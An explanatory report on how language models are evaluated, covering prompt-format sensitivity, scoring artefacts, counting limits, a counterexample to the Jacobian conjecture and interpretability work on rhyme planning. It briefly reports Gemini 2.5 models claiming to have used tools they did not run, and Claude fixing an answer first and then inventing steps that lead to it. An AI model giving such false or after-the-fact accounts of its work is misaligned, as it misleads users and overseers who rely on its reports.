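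Scores varied similarly across the four versions whether the prompt was a plain request, told the model to think carefully and check its work, or allowed only the final answer, but the average score depended on the prompt.

In the control questions, the models had to say how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, or how many girls there are in total. The last question has the same answer as the original, *M* + 1. Models that had scored close to zero on the original did well on the controls, and the large swings in scores mostly disappeared. The models could therefore read the numbers, add them and count Alice as a girl. They seem to have had trouble seeing the family from the brother's point of view.

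Nezhurina and colleagues describe the four versions as one template with different numbers, but the order changes too. Versions 1 and 4 mention the brothers first, while versions 2 and 3 mention the sisters first. The versions on which GPT-4 scored highest and lowest differ in both numbers and order, so either could have caused the gap. Neither changes the reasoning needed to solve the puzzle, so the swings in score show a real weakness. Strictly speaking, though, changing the numbers makes a new question, so the scores vary between very similar questions more than between wordings of one question.

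### The same puzzles with reasoning models

By the time reasoning models arrived, the original puzzle had been on the web for months. Claude 3.5 Sonnet already solved nearly all its versions but did badly on a similar puzzle with both Alice and a brother called Bob. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, showed the same pattern after it was trained on examples of the original puzzle. Claude may therefore have succeeded because its training data included the puzzle, although the model came out only weeks after the puzzle, which left little time for this to happen.

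For the reasoning models, Nezhurina and colleagues used newer puzzles. One replaces the siblings with male and female friends and states that they are all friends with one another and have no other friends. These are some of the averages over six versions, next to scores on MATH-500, a set of much harder mathematics problems:

| Reasoning model | Friends puzzle | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 69.8% | 89.0% |
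| DeepSeek-R1 | 58.8% | 97.3% |
| R1-Distilled-Llama-70B | 53.7% | 94.5% |
| o1-mini | 52.9% | 90.0% |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen-7B | 10.7% | 92.8% |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | 0.3% | 94.3% |

These scores can't be compared directly with GPT-4's 48 per cent, which comes from a different puzzle. On a fairer comparison, across the friends puzzle and two harder ones, large conventional models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B averaged well below 20 per cent. Most of the larger reasoning models averaged 30 to 60 per cent, and o3-mini and o1-preview averaged more than 70. DeepSeek built R1 from V3, so most of R1's gain over V3 probably comes from its training in reasoning.

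Most reasoning models' scores still varied widely between versions of the same puzzle. Even o1-preview, whose scores were steady on the other puzzles, scored below 60 per cent on one version of a puzzle about two circles of colleagues and above 80 per cent on another.

The 0.3 per cent score for R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B is odd, since another R1-distilled model less than a quarter of its size scored 10.7 per cent. Nezhurina and colleagues say the models followed the required answer format, but the low score is a good reason to read the raw answers, which they have published.

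All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates don't describe today's leading models. The study's claim also became more modest between versions: the first, *Alice in Wonderland* (2024), had "Complete Reasoning Breakdown" in its title, while the final one refers to "generalization deficits". The later wording fits the results better, because GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus often reached the right answer by correct reasoning.

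### An 88-point spread from formatting

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, made much smaller changes. They kept the instructions and examples the same and varied only details such as colons, spaces, line breaks, capitals and the labels of answer options. For each task, they calculated

spread = accuracy with the best format − accuracy with the worst format

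In one task, the model classifies the stereotype in a passage as one of four kinds. Removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" in the prompt raised accuracy from 4.3 to 82.6 per cent. Random guessing would give 25 per cent, so the colons must have pushed the model towards wrong answers.

With ten formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 percentage points. The study's best-known figure is a spread of 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B, but its largest is 87.6 points, for LLaMA-2-70B. The 87.6-point spread came from searching 320 formats for the best and the worst, and LLaMA-2-70B's median spread was 17.1 points. GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.2.

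Formatting also affected which model scored higher. When LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points with one format, the other model led by at least two points with a different format 14 per cent of the time.

### The objection that scoring is to blame

Sclar and colleagues' results suggest that some of this sensitivity depends on how the answers are marked. Colons lowered accuracy when the researchers checked which of the permitted answers the model gave the highest probability. When they instead checked whether the model's written reply began with the expected answer, apparently using the same model, the format with colons was more accurate, by 61.2 to 33.2 per cent.

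Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that rigid scoring accounts for much of the sensitivity to prompt wording that earlier studies reported. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, when they scored the open models by the probabilities of the answer options, the accuracy of Gemma 2, a small Google model, ranged from 25 to 90 per cent across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged the written replies against the correct answers, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. The average correlation between rankings of the four open models under different templates also rose, from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means the same order.

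This is strong evidence that scoring can create a large spread. It doesn't show that scoring created all of the earlier spreads, because Hua and colleagues used newer models and different templates, and didn't rerun the Llama 2 tests.

Their check by human markers also supports a narrower conclusion than theirs. The markers judged answers to 300 questions, each asked with all 12 templates. For 73 per cent of the questions, the answers were either all correct or all incorrect. For the other 27 per cent, at least one template changed the result. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the figure was 32 per cent. Random sampling can't explain the changes because the models used greedy decoding. A model's average score can stay almost the same while its answers to individual questions switch between right and wrong, as long as the changes balance. This matters for crowd-run checks, which usually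 consist of one question.

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that rewording questions can also change average scores. Of 34 models, 28 did worse on reworded questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test, than on the originals, and only one did better. The models' ranking stayed largely the same. Average accuracy was the same for the first and last sets of rewordings, so paraphrasing doesn't seem to have made the questions steadily harder. The models may have done better on the originals because they had seen that wording in training.

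### What this means for exact rules

Even when a task has an exact rule, a scoring program has to find the answer in the model's reply before it can apply the rule. If one prompt leads a model to reply "3" and another leads it to reply "There are three", a program that accepts only "3" will mark the second reply wrong, and the model's counting will appear to depend on the prompt when only its phrasing does. A prompt that makes a model introduce its haiku with a sentence can cause the same problem.

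The results on MATH suggest that a rule-based scorer can give consistent scores across templates if it recognises the same answer in different forms. Hua and colleagues' scorer for MATH simplified mathematical expressions and recognised equivalent ones, and its results varied about as little between templates as the AI judge's.

A program is safer for counting syllables than an AI judge, which may miscount them. AI judges are also sensitive to how their prompts are worded. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), rewording the instructions to two AI judges reversed their majority preference in 5 of 20 cases. Those judges chose between two answers, which leaves more room for opinion than comparing a number with an answer key.

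Evidence is mixed on whether wording still matters after better scoring. Sclar and colleagues found large spreads in scores on ten tasks with one short correct answer, such as naming the second letter of a word. Replies had to begin with the answer to pass, so a correct "The second letter is t" would have failed. In *Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap* (2026), a neutral rewording lowered the score of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, from 91.3 to 55.1 per cent on one task. A tester can check whether scoring contributes to such differences by marking a sample of replies to each wording by hand. If the verifier rejects more correct replies under one wording than another, scoring explains at least part of the difference.

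### Reasoning mode, versions and tools

For strong reasoning models, settings can matter more than wording. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested eight models on questions from the American law school admission test. One prompt asked for the answer, another described an expert and a method, and a third allowed only a letter in reply. GPT-5 scored 98.8, 98.6 and 98.6 per cent on 1,037 questions. Such high scores leave little room for improvement, but two small models that scored around 57 and 63 per cent also varied by no more than 1.5 points across the prompts. The letter-only prompt probably did so little harm because these models reason before they reply. Switching off that reasoning, which was possible for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, lowered accuracy by up to 8 points.

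Reasoning doesn't always make a model less sensitive to wording. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) had models score recorded sequences of actions against written instructions. Reasoning made GPT-5.1 more consistent across paraphrases but made Claude Sonnet 4.6 less consistent.

There is less evidence on hidden instructions. *Prompting Science Report 1* (2025) found no noticeable change in average performance after removing the system prompt, although results on individual questions may have changed. Removing the instruction about how to format the answer lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 8.6 percentage points. Part of this drop may come from the kind of scoring problem that Hua and colleagues describe.

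A model's name isn't enough to identify it either. When Nezhurina and colleagues ranked 58 models by average score on the original Alice puzzle, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 came third and the November 2023 version came 52nd.

According to *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), Gemini 2.5 models occasionally claimed to have used external tools. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning mentioned a program written to test possible answers. The record of tool calls is better evidence of whether a model ran code than the model's own account, which may be wrong.

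*Investigating Human--AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) is a good example of how to separate the effects of wording and settings. It tested two prompts at each of two levels of reasoning effort and collected 100 responses to each puzzle under all four conditions. Changing the prompt and the effort together would have made it impossible to tell which one made the difference. The paper also reports the model versions, the 8,192-token limit and the absence of tools.

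### Four ways to ask for a haiku

The following prompts look like small variations on one request, but they test different things:

| Prompt | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Write a haiku. | Which form the model chooses when the prompt names none |
| Write a 5-7-5 haiku. | Whether it can write to a stated syllable count |
| Write a 5-7-5 haiku and count the syllables in each line. | Whether it can write to the count and also count the result |
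| Write a 5-7-5 haiku and use code to check each line. | What the model and the tool can do together |

A poem with three, five and three syllables is an acceptable answer to the first prompt, since many English-language poets don't use 5-7-5. The share of 5-7-5 poems therefore measures the model's habits. Counting the others as failures would penalise the model for breaking a rule that the prompt didn't state.

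The second prompt states the rule, so a poem with the wrong count has failed. Small additions to a prompt can still change what it tests. Matthews and Hamilton told models to produce only the poem, which makes it easy to extract but prevents a model with its reasoning mode off from writing a draft and correcting it.

The third prompt needs separate scores for the poem and the counts. If the lines have five, eight and five syllables and the model writes 5, 8, 5 beside them, it has counted correctly but broken the syllable rule. If it writes 5, 7, 5, it may have miscounted or copied the numbers from the prompt. Correct counts on correct poems prove little because they may also be copied, so faulty poems are more informative. Counting a finished line can't improve it, so to learn whether counting helps, the tester should ask for a draft, a count and a revised poem, and score only the revision.

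With the fourth prompt, whether the code runs and how its result is used depend on the model. Sharma and colleagues avoided this uncertainty by running the syllable check outside the model on every poem. Either way, the tester shouldn't mark the poems with the same syllable counter that the model used. If both use a dictionary that gives "fire" two syllables, their counts will match on every line containing the word, even if a reader would count differently.

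These four scores come from tests that differ in the task or the available help, so differences between them don't measure prompt sensitivity. A tester can measure it by rewording one of the prompts, for example by replacing "Write a 5-7-5 haiku" with "Compose a haiku with lines of five, seven and five syllables".

### Reporting the mean and the spread

Suppose a tester tries five wordings of the second prompt on the same 100 subjects, and the model writes 92, 90, 88, 86 and 74 correct haiku. The mean is 86 per cent. The standard deviation across *k* wordings with scores *x*₁ to *x*ₖ and mean *x̄* is

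*s* = √[((*x*₁ − *x̄*)² + … + (*xₖ* − *x̄*)²) / (*k* − 1)]

which gives 7.1 percentage points here. If all five wordings were equally good, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 3.5 points with 100 poems each, so wording probably matters. A useful report would read "86 per cent on average, standard deviation 7 points, range 74 to 92, five wordings, 100 poems each", together with the exact prompts and settings.

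The margin of error is about 3 points for these five wordings alone. For other wordings that users might choose, it is about 9 points, if these five are like a random sample of them. Generating more poems with the same five prompts would hardly reduce the 9-point margin.

Reporting only the best prompt would give 92 per cent, which is more than a typical user would get and is partly luck. Even if every wording had a true success rate of 86 per cent, the best of five would score about 90 on average and the worst about 82. With 20 wordings, these figures would be about 92 and 80. The gap grows with the number of wordings tried, which is one reason Sclar and colleagues found such a large spread across 320 formats.

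Comparing models by their best prompts can also change which one comes out ahead. A rival model that scored 91, 91, 90, 90 and 88 per cent would have the higher mean, 90 per cent, but the lower best score, 91 per cent against 92. Using one model's best prompt for both would be no fairer. In Sclar and colleagues' tests, a format that beat another on one model also beat it on a second model only 56 to 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

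A prompt with a low score may still work well for some subjects. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, found that the combination of wording and example accounted for 54 per cent of the variation in results on individual examples. One wording was rarely the best or the worst for all of them. The prompt with 74 correct haiku may well have succeeded on subjects where the prompt with 92 failed.

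When a test compares several models, its report should cover whether rewording the prompt changes their ranking as well as their scores. If a rewording lowers every model's score by 15 points, the ranking stays the same, but any claim about how often a model succeeds no longer holds. *AlienBench* (2026), a creative-writing test with five rewordings of its main prompt, measures changes in ranking and scores separately.

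Testers can reasonably choose the best prompt when they want to measure what a model is capable of, but they should choose it on one set of subjects and report its score on another. If the prompt scored 92 on the first set and 87 on 100 new subjects, they should report 87.

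## What a failure or a success shows about reasoning

Even a carefully measured success rate leaves open whether a model reasons. People who share a miscounted "strawberry" often rely on an argument like this:

1. The task requires only a simple rule.
2. A system that reasons applies a simple rule correctly in every case.
3. The model gets some cases wrong.
4. Therefore, the model does not reason.

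The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them.

The third premise is usually true, but it can be hard to establish. In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026), two engineers at Stanford, gave Claude Fable 5 tasks about grids of digits, and a content filter prevented an answer to 103 of 244 requests. They dropped the results, but a program that marked missing answers as wrong would have recorded 103 failures. They also tested a company that resells access to AI models. Eight products with different Claude names gave nearly identical answers, and those sold as GPT and Grok models matched one small OpenAI model answer for answer. A customer who posted these products' mistakes would have attributed them to the wrong model.

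A task can be hard even when its rule is simple. To count the r's in "strawberry", a model must also know the word's letters, which aren't visible in its tokens, and keep track of the total. Adding one is simple, but doing it 600 times without losing one's place takes concentration.

The second premise is the weakest, because people make mistakes too. The annotator for PhonologyBench miscounted the syllables in about one sentence in ten, and more than a quarter of the 10,000 people who answered the car wash question wrongly chose to walk. If a single error proved that a system doesn't reason, it would also prove that people don't. A sceptic can make the weaker claim that a reasoning system *usually* applies a simple rule correctly, but testing that requires a success rate and a fair comparison, which a screenshot can't provide.

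### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists commonly describe such mistakes by distinguishing competence, which is what a system knows, from performance, which is what it does when it has to use that knowledge. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction, and Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that people who compare humans with machines have neglected it. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". A sentence with several nested clauses can overload a listener's memory even if the listener knows all the grammar.

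Psychologists who study infants find out whether a failure comes from missing knowledge or from some other obstacle by removing the obstacle and testing again. Babies may drop their toys because they know nothing about gravity, or because they have poor control of their hands. When researchers show them a puppet show in which an object floats without support, the babies stare longer than they do at an object resting on a surface, which suggests they know that unsupported objects should fall.

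The same method can also confirm that a competence is missing. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him American Sign Language. He learned some signs but not the grammar. Because signing removed the most obvious obstacle, Firestone thinks it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

In letter counting, switching on a model's reasoning mode can remove an obstacle to a correct answer. GPT-5.4's mistakes on "waspbewwy" disappeared with the mode on, so they were failures of performance. If the model had kept failing with the word spelled out and plenty of room for working, a lack of competence would have been a better explanation.

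The distinction can easily become an excuse, since a model's defenders can blame any failure on some constraint. It is useful only if they name the constraint and somebody tests it. Firestone describes nine image-recognition networks that learned to tell whether one shape enclosed another, but did little better than chance at telling whether two shapes were the same. Neither low visual acuity nor a restricted choice of answers could explain that failure.

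Sceptics can make the opposite mistake by comparing a machine's actual performance with an ideal of human competence. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls this bias "anthropofabulation" and points out that critics have been much more sceptical about the machine's side of such comparisons than about the human side.

### A person with a pencil

A sceptic can still reasonably argue that a model's counting failures look less like slips if its method stops working beyond a certain length, even with plenty of time and room for notes. People miscount when they are tired or hurried, and a longer row takes more time and invites more slips. But a person with a pencil can cross off each item, and that method works at any length as long as their patience lasts.

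Dai and Fan describe counting as one of the few remaining text tasks that every model eventually fails but that a person with a pencil could continue indefinitely. They tested no people, so their claim about people is an assumption, though a reasonable one.

With a pencil, however, a person can both record the count and mark the items. A model can write down a count, but it can't mark its input. Firestone recommends placing people under the machine's restrictions as well as the reverse. Here, restricting people in this way would mean letting them write on a separate sheet but not touch or point at the row. They would probably lose their place fairly often in a row of 300 identical letters.

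### How far models can count

Dai and Fan gave 205 models a row of identical items and asked how many there were. The standard row was the letter a, repeated with a comma and a space between copies. They told the models to return only one whole number and disabled all tools. They started with a single item, added one at a time, and asked once at each length. An answer that was off by one counted as wrong.

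The result for each model is its counting capacity, the longest row that it still counts exactly more often than not. The position of the first mistake would be a poor measure, because in 284 of the 296 measurements the model gave a correct answer at some greater length. (Many models have two measurements, with the reasoning mode on and off.) Dai and Fan instead looked for the cut that best divides the record into a mostly correct part and a mostly incorrect one. Suppose a tester tries *n* lengths, and a cut after the first *k* leaves *c*₁ correct answers before it and *c*₂ after it. With *p*₁ and *p*₂ as the success rates on the two sides, the cut's score is

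*c*₁ ln *p*₁ + (*k* − *c*₁) ln(1 − *p*₁) + *c*₂ ln *p*₂ + (*n* − *k* − *c*₂) ln(1 − *p*₂)

where *p*₁ must be above a half and *p*₂ below it, and 0 ln 0 counts as zero. The cut with the highest score gives the capacity. If a model gets lengths 1 to 12 right except for 5 and 9 to 12, a cut just before the first mistake scores −5.3 and a cut after 8 scores −3.0. Its capacity is therefore 8, and the mistake at 5 was a slip.

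Every model whose test reached a clear result eventually lost count. The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627, for Claude Opus 4 with its reasoning mode on. Accuracy fell sharply, typically from above 80 per cent to below 20 per cent over a stretch one-tenth as long as the capacity.

The correct answers below the limit can't be guesses. Even a model that could always narrow the answer to four possibilities would have less than a 1-in-1,000 chance of getting more than half of the first 49 lengths right. The errors above the limit partly follow a pattern. In 32 of its 47 errors there, Gemini 3.7 Flash was exactly 100 too low, much like a person who counts carefully but says "two hundred" twice.

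Dai and Fan stress how little the limit has risen. The median grew only 1.6-fold between the 2023 and 2026 models, while the amount of text a typical model can take in grew about 80-fold. But the 2023 group has only four models. The median was 35 for 2023, 27 for 2024 and 56 for 2026, so it has roughly doubled since 2024.

Newer models don't always count further. Claude Opus 4.6 had a counting capacity of about 620, while its successor, Claude Opus 4.7, had a capacity of about 157. But Opus 4.7 was better at avoiding the traps in Wu and colleagues' questions inspired by the car wash, so the counting test can't be measuring reasoning in general.

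The choice of symbols matters too. Claude Sonnet 5 counted 89 a's with commas between them but only 19 with section signs (§). Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 370 to 42. Repeated tests of one model can differ by 20 to 30 per cent, far too little to explain these drops. A system that added one for each item, whatever the item looked like, would get the same result with any separator, so the drops are some of the best evidence on the sceptic's side.

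The capacities still have meaning, because models that count far with one symbol tend to count far with others. Across 16 models and 11 combinations of symbol and separator, differences between models accounted for 77 per cent of the variation in capacity (on a logarithmic scale), and the symbols alone accounted for 6 per cent. These shares depend on the models compared. Among six open models with similar capacities, differences between models accounted for 39 per cent and the symbols for 30 per cent.

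### Reasoning mode and identical items

Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning mode on and off. The median change in capacity was zero, although the median model used 224 times as many output tokens with the mode on.

| Model | Capacity, reasoning off | Capacity, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 580 | 627 |
| GPT-5.4 | 208 | 174 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 179 | 132 |
| GPT-5.2 | 113 | 152 |
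| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92 | 89 |
| Kimi K3 | 54 | 51 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 12 | at least 70 |

Some changes, such as DeepSeek's, were much larger than the median. In 16 of the 77 pairs, the reasoning reached the output limit before the model had clearly lost count. With the limit four times as high, the median change across all the pairs was still only one item. The comparison is imperfect because some models write out their working even with the mode off. In a follow-up test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in most replies, although it was told to return only a number.

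Written working helps a model count letters in "strawberry" because it can name its place in the word, which it can't do in a row of identical a's. If it writes "40 so far" partway along the row, it has recorded the count but not its place. To continue, it has to find the 41st a, which looks exactly like the 40th and the 42nd, and the obvious way to do that is to count again from the beginning.

Numbering the items (1: a, 2: a, 3: a) doesn't remove the difficulty of counting them. A model can write a numbered list of any length, so it must already have some sense of the row's length to stop in the right place. Dai and Fan read the written reasoning behind 697 wrong answers. In 96 cases the list continued past the end of the row, and in 125 it stopped at a round number. One model counted to 1,000, then wrote that this had been a simulation and that it still had to count the actual row. Some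 companies show only a summary of a model's reasoning, so these figures describe the displayed text and may miss part of the process.

Dai and Fan tested whether long procedures are the problem by giving three models tasks in which every step has its own label. In one task, the model has to follow a shuffled chain of words, each pointing to another, to its end. Claude Sonnet 5, which loses count at around 90 items, could follow about 300 links. It also kept a running total through 320 additions and subtractions without reaching a limit. It can therefore apply a simple rule hundreds of times if it can tell the steps apart, which is strong evidence that its counting failures don't come from a general inability to follow rules.

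Models also miscount when the items in a row differ, so identical items don't fully explain the errors. Six open models had to count one kind of item in mixed rows and answer immediately. They were right only 10 to 48 per cent of the time, even when the number to count was well within their usual capacity.

A code tool would not necessarily remove the limit either. When Dai and Fan asked two models to copy the row into a tool, with no counting involved, Gemini 3.7 Flash made exact copies up to 420 items and Claude Sonnet 5 up to 448. On longer rows, one model left out whole blocks and the other repeated them. A program would count such a copy accurately, but the total would be wrong for the original row. Letting the program read the original text avoids this problem, because the model doesn't have to retype it.

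### A running count inside the model

Dai and Fan also looked for the count in the hidden states of the six open models. Like Datta and colleagues with letters, they found that a simple formula could recover it, most accurately from the early layers. Past a model's limit, the early layers still contained a weakened trace of the number, but the last layer no longer contained it in a usable form.

A more revealing experiment tested whether copying a model's internal states could transfer a count from one row to another. Suppose one row has 20 items and another has 30. The researchers copied the internal states for the last few items of the longer row into the shorter one, without changing the shorter row's text, and then added five new items to it. A model that relied on the text would answer 25, and one that continued from the copied states would answer 35. GPT-OSS-20B gave exactly the answer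 expected from the copied states in 10 of 13 trials, Gemma 4 26B in 9 of 20, and GPT-OSS-120B in 7 of 18. When the researchers copied a row's own states back into it, the answers didn't change.

At least some models therefore keep a running count. It is more than a guess based on how long the text looks, though it is fragile and has a limit.

### How the claims changed between versions

The first version of the study, Dai and Fan's *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (May 2026), was much harsher. Dai and Fan wrote that once a model has used up its count-like internal states, "the illusion of rule following disappears". They concluded that all models "lack open-ended logical generalization" and can't stably execute simple rules they have learned.

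The later text presents counting as a possible test of "task modeling", the ability to keep a summary of a task. Every step contributes to this summary, and no single part of the text records it. The later text also states that the study doesn't show that counting is necessary or sufficient for long tasks.

Some of the evidence weakened between the first version of the paper and the later one. In the first version, GPT-5.4 mini had to count while solving another problem. It counted worse when the problem involved reasoning or code, and the researchers inferred that the two tasks compete for the same limited resource. For the later version, they tried several second tasks on two other models and ran each combination five times. In each model, only one second task lowered counting capacity more than the controls did on average, and for Gemini 3.7 Flash that difference could have been due to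 chance. In single runs, another task had seemed to lower capacity by 36 per cent in one model and 28 per cent in the other, but the effect disappeared on repetition.

Both versions of the study report that every model loses count far short of the amount of text it can take in. Their numbers aren't directly comparable, because the first version sampled random lengths and the later one tried them in order. The claim of an "illusion of rule following" comes from the first version and is stronger than the later version's claim.

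### Counting and long tasks

Counting a's has little practical use, so the test matters mainly if it predicts something more useful. Dai and Fan compared models' counting capacities with scores on 66 public benchmarks. The most interesting link was with the task horizon published by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. The task horizon is the estimated length of task a model can complete about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

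Stronger models tend to do better at everything, so scores on counting and on long tasks would correlate even if the two abilities were unrelated. The researchers therefore calculated a partial correlation, which in effect compares models with similar scores on a general index from Epoch AI. It was 0.74 across 24 models, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.39 to 0.87. Two other benchmarks had looked equally promising, but their partial correlations were only 0.07 and 0.30.

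Screening 66 benchmarks will probably turn up an impressive correlation by luck. The correlation with METR's horizon remained significant after a correction for this (p < 0.004), and it was still 0.65 without Anthropic's models. It is less clear that counting helps predict a new model's horizon. Adding counting capacity to the general index improved predictions in the main analysis, but the uncertainty was large enough that the true effect could be zero or harmful.

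Individual models also show how loose the link is:

| Model | Counting capacity | METR task horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 627 | 100 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 622 | 719 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | 152 | 352 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 101 | 137 minutes |

Claude Opus 4 counts further than any other model in the study, but its horizon is shorter than GPT-5's and one-seventh as long as Claude Opus 4.6's, so a large counting capacity isn't enough for long tasks. Dai and Fan also admit that it is unclear why counting without tools should predict the success of agents that can keep notes. They suggest, though nobody has tested it, that an agent has to reread its notes at every step, so the same internal limit might apply to how much of them it can use.

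### Claude Fable 5 and the Jacobian conjecture

In Dai and Fan's main test, Claude Fable 5 lost count at 317 items, and in five repeats it lost count at between 328 and 341. On 19 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician who works at Anthropic and Harvard, announced that the Jacobian conjecture is false and thanked "my other close friend fable". Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026) identifies "fable" as Claude Fable 5, the same version that lost count in the test.

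The conjecture, which dates in its current form from 1939, is about maps that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how it stretches or squashes space around each point. If the determinant is never zero, the map can be undone near any given point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another map of the same kind can undo the whole thing. Alpöge posted this map:

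F(x, y, z) = ( (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy), y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z )

The map's determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends three different points, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). The map can't be undone because that result could have come from any of the three.

Anyone can check the three points with pencil and paper. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) verified the example with a computer proof checker in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. Gao (2026) then constructed others in every higher dimension in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*. The scoring is not in doubt, and the model can't have memorised the answer because nobody had it yet.

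The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) argues in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that brute force was highly unlikely to find the counterexample. The determinant could have had 1,329 non-constant coefficients (21 × 20 × 19 / 6 − 1), and every one had to be zero. An early copy of Tao's post gives the number as 1,299, but this small slip doesn't affect his argument, and nobody would take it as evidence that he can't reason.

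Claude Fable 5 loses count too, yet it did much of the work of refuting a conjecture that had been open for 87 years, which suggests that a system can lose count and still reason. A sceptic can reply that finding a counterexample doesn't take much reasoning, since a model might produce promising candidates with little understanding and test them with little computation. Smithsonian Magazine quotes the mathematician Andrew Blumberg as saying that the result mostly shows there are "a lot of polynomials". *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes Akhil Mathew, who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, as saying that "it would be nice to be able to tell a story" about why the example works. According to Gao, another mathematician supplied a geometric explanation four days after the announcement.

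Tao's calculation is evidence against blind search, but it doesn't show that the model had a full understanding. The announcement leaves out how much Alpöge guided the model and how many other problems the model had failed to solve. A famous counterexample, like a viral screenshot, is a selected result. It is good evidence of capability, since luck alone is unlikely to produce it, but it can't show how reliably the model does mathematics.

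The conditions were probably very different too. Dai and Fan allowed no tools and asked for a single number. The published accounts of the Jacobian result don't specify which tools Claude Fable 5 had, but mathematicians rarely forbid them. Anthropic says that in a separate project on the Riemann zeta function, Claude used other copies of itself to review its proofs and downloaded 54 papers to check that its result was new.

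The two results are compatible. Mathematical working consists of different symbols on different lines, so a model can refer back to a particular step, as it can in the chain of words. In a row of a's, the items are identical, so the model has no particular one to refer back to. Firestone noted this contrast in 2020, citing machines that solved college-level mathematics problems but could fail on 1+1+1+1+1+1+1, which also requires counting identical items.

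The second premise is therefore very hard to defend, unless one defines reasoning so strictly that much of research mathematics doesn't qualify. One can still draw the narrower conclusion that Claude Fable 5, without tools, can't reliably keep an exact count of much more than 300 identical items, so a program is a better choice for a user who needs such a count.

### Choosing the rhyme before the line

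A success needs as much interpretation as a failure, because different processes can produce the same poem. A model that completes a rhyming couplet may have planned the rhyme, or it may have written word by word and found one only at the end of the line.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, writes such couplets. It traces which internal features, patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, influenced each word. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

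According to Anthropic's summary of the research, the team had expected the model to write without much forethought. Instead, they found that it picked out possible rhyming words, including "rabbit", before it began the second line, and that these words shaped the line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". This is much better evidence of planning than the couplet itself, because the line changed when the researchers altered the supposed plan.

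The finding undermines the popular argument that a language model can't plan because it produces one token at a time, since the calculation behind each token can take later words into account. It doesn't show that the model plans syllables. Both lines of the carrot couplet have ten syllables, but the experiment was about the rhyme, and a model could match the lengths by following a learned pattern. To show that a model plans a haiku's syllables, researchers would have to find an internal count of the syllables still to come, change it, and see whether the line became longer or shorter.

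*What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes the earlier evidence as qualitative, proposes much simpler ways to measure planning, and tries them on rhymes and question answering. Simpler methods matter because tracing features is laborious, and one small model from 2025 is a narrow basis for claims about models in general.

Planning isn't always a sign of good reasoning. In the comments under *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's post about the research, a reader compares planning rhymes with another of the post's examples, in which Claude settles on the answer to a mathematics problem and then makes up steps that lead to it. Choosing the ending first is good technique in a poem, but in a calculation it makes the written working worthless as a check on the answer. Dai and Fan found the same pattern in 57 of the 697 wrong answers whose reasoning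 they read, where the model had named a number before it started to count and all its later checks agreed with that number.
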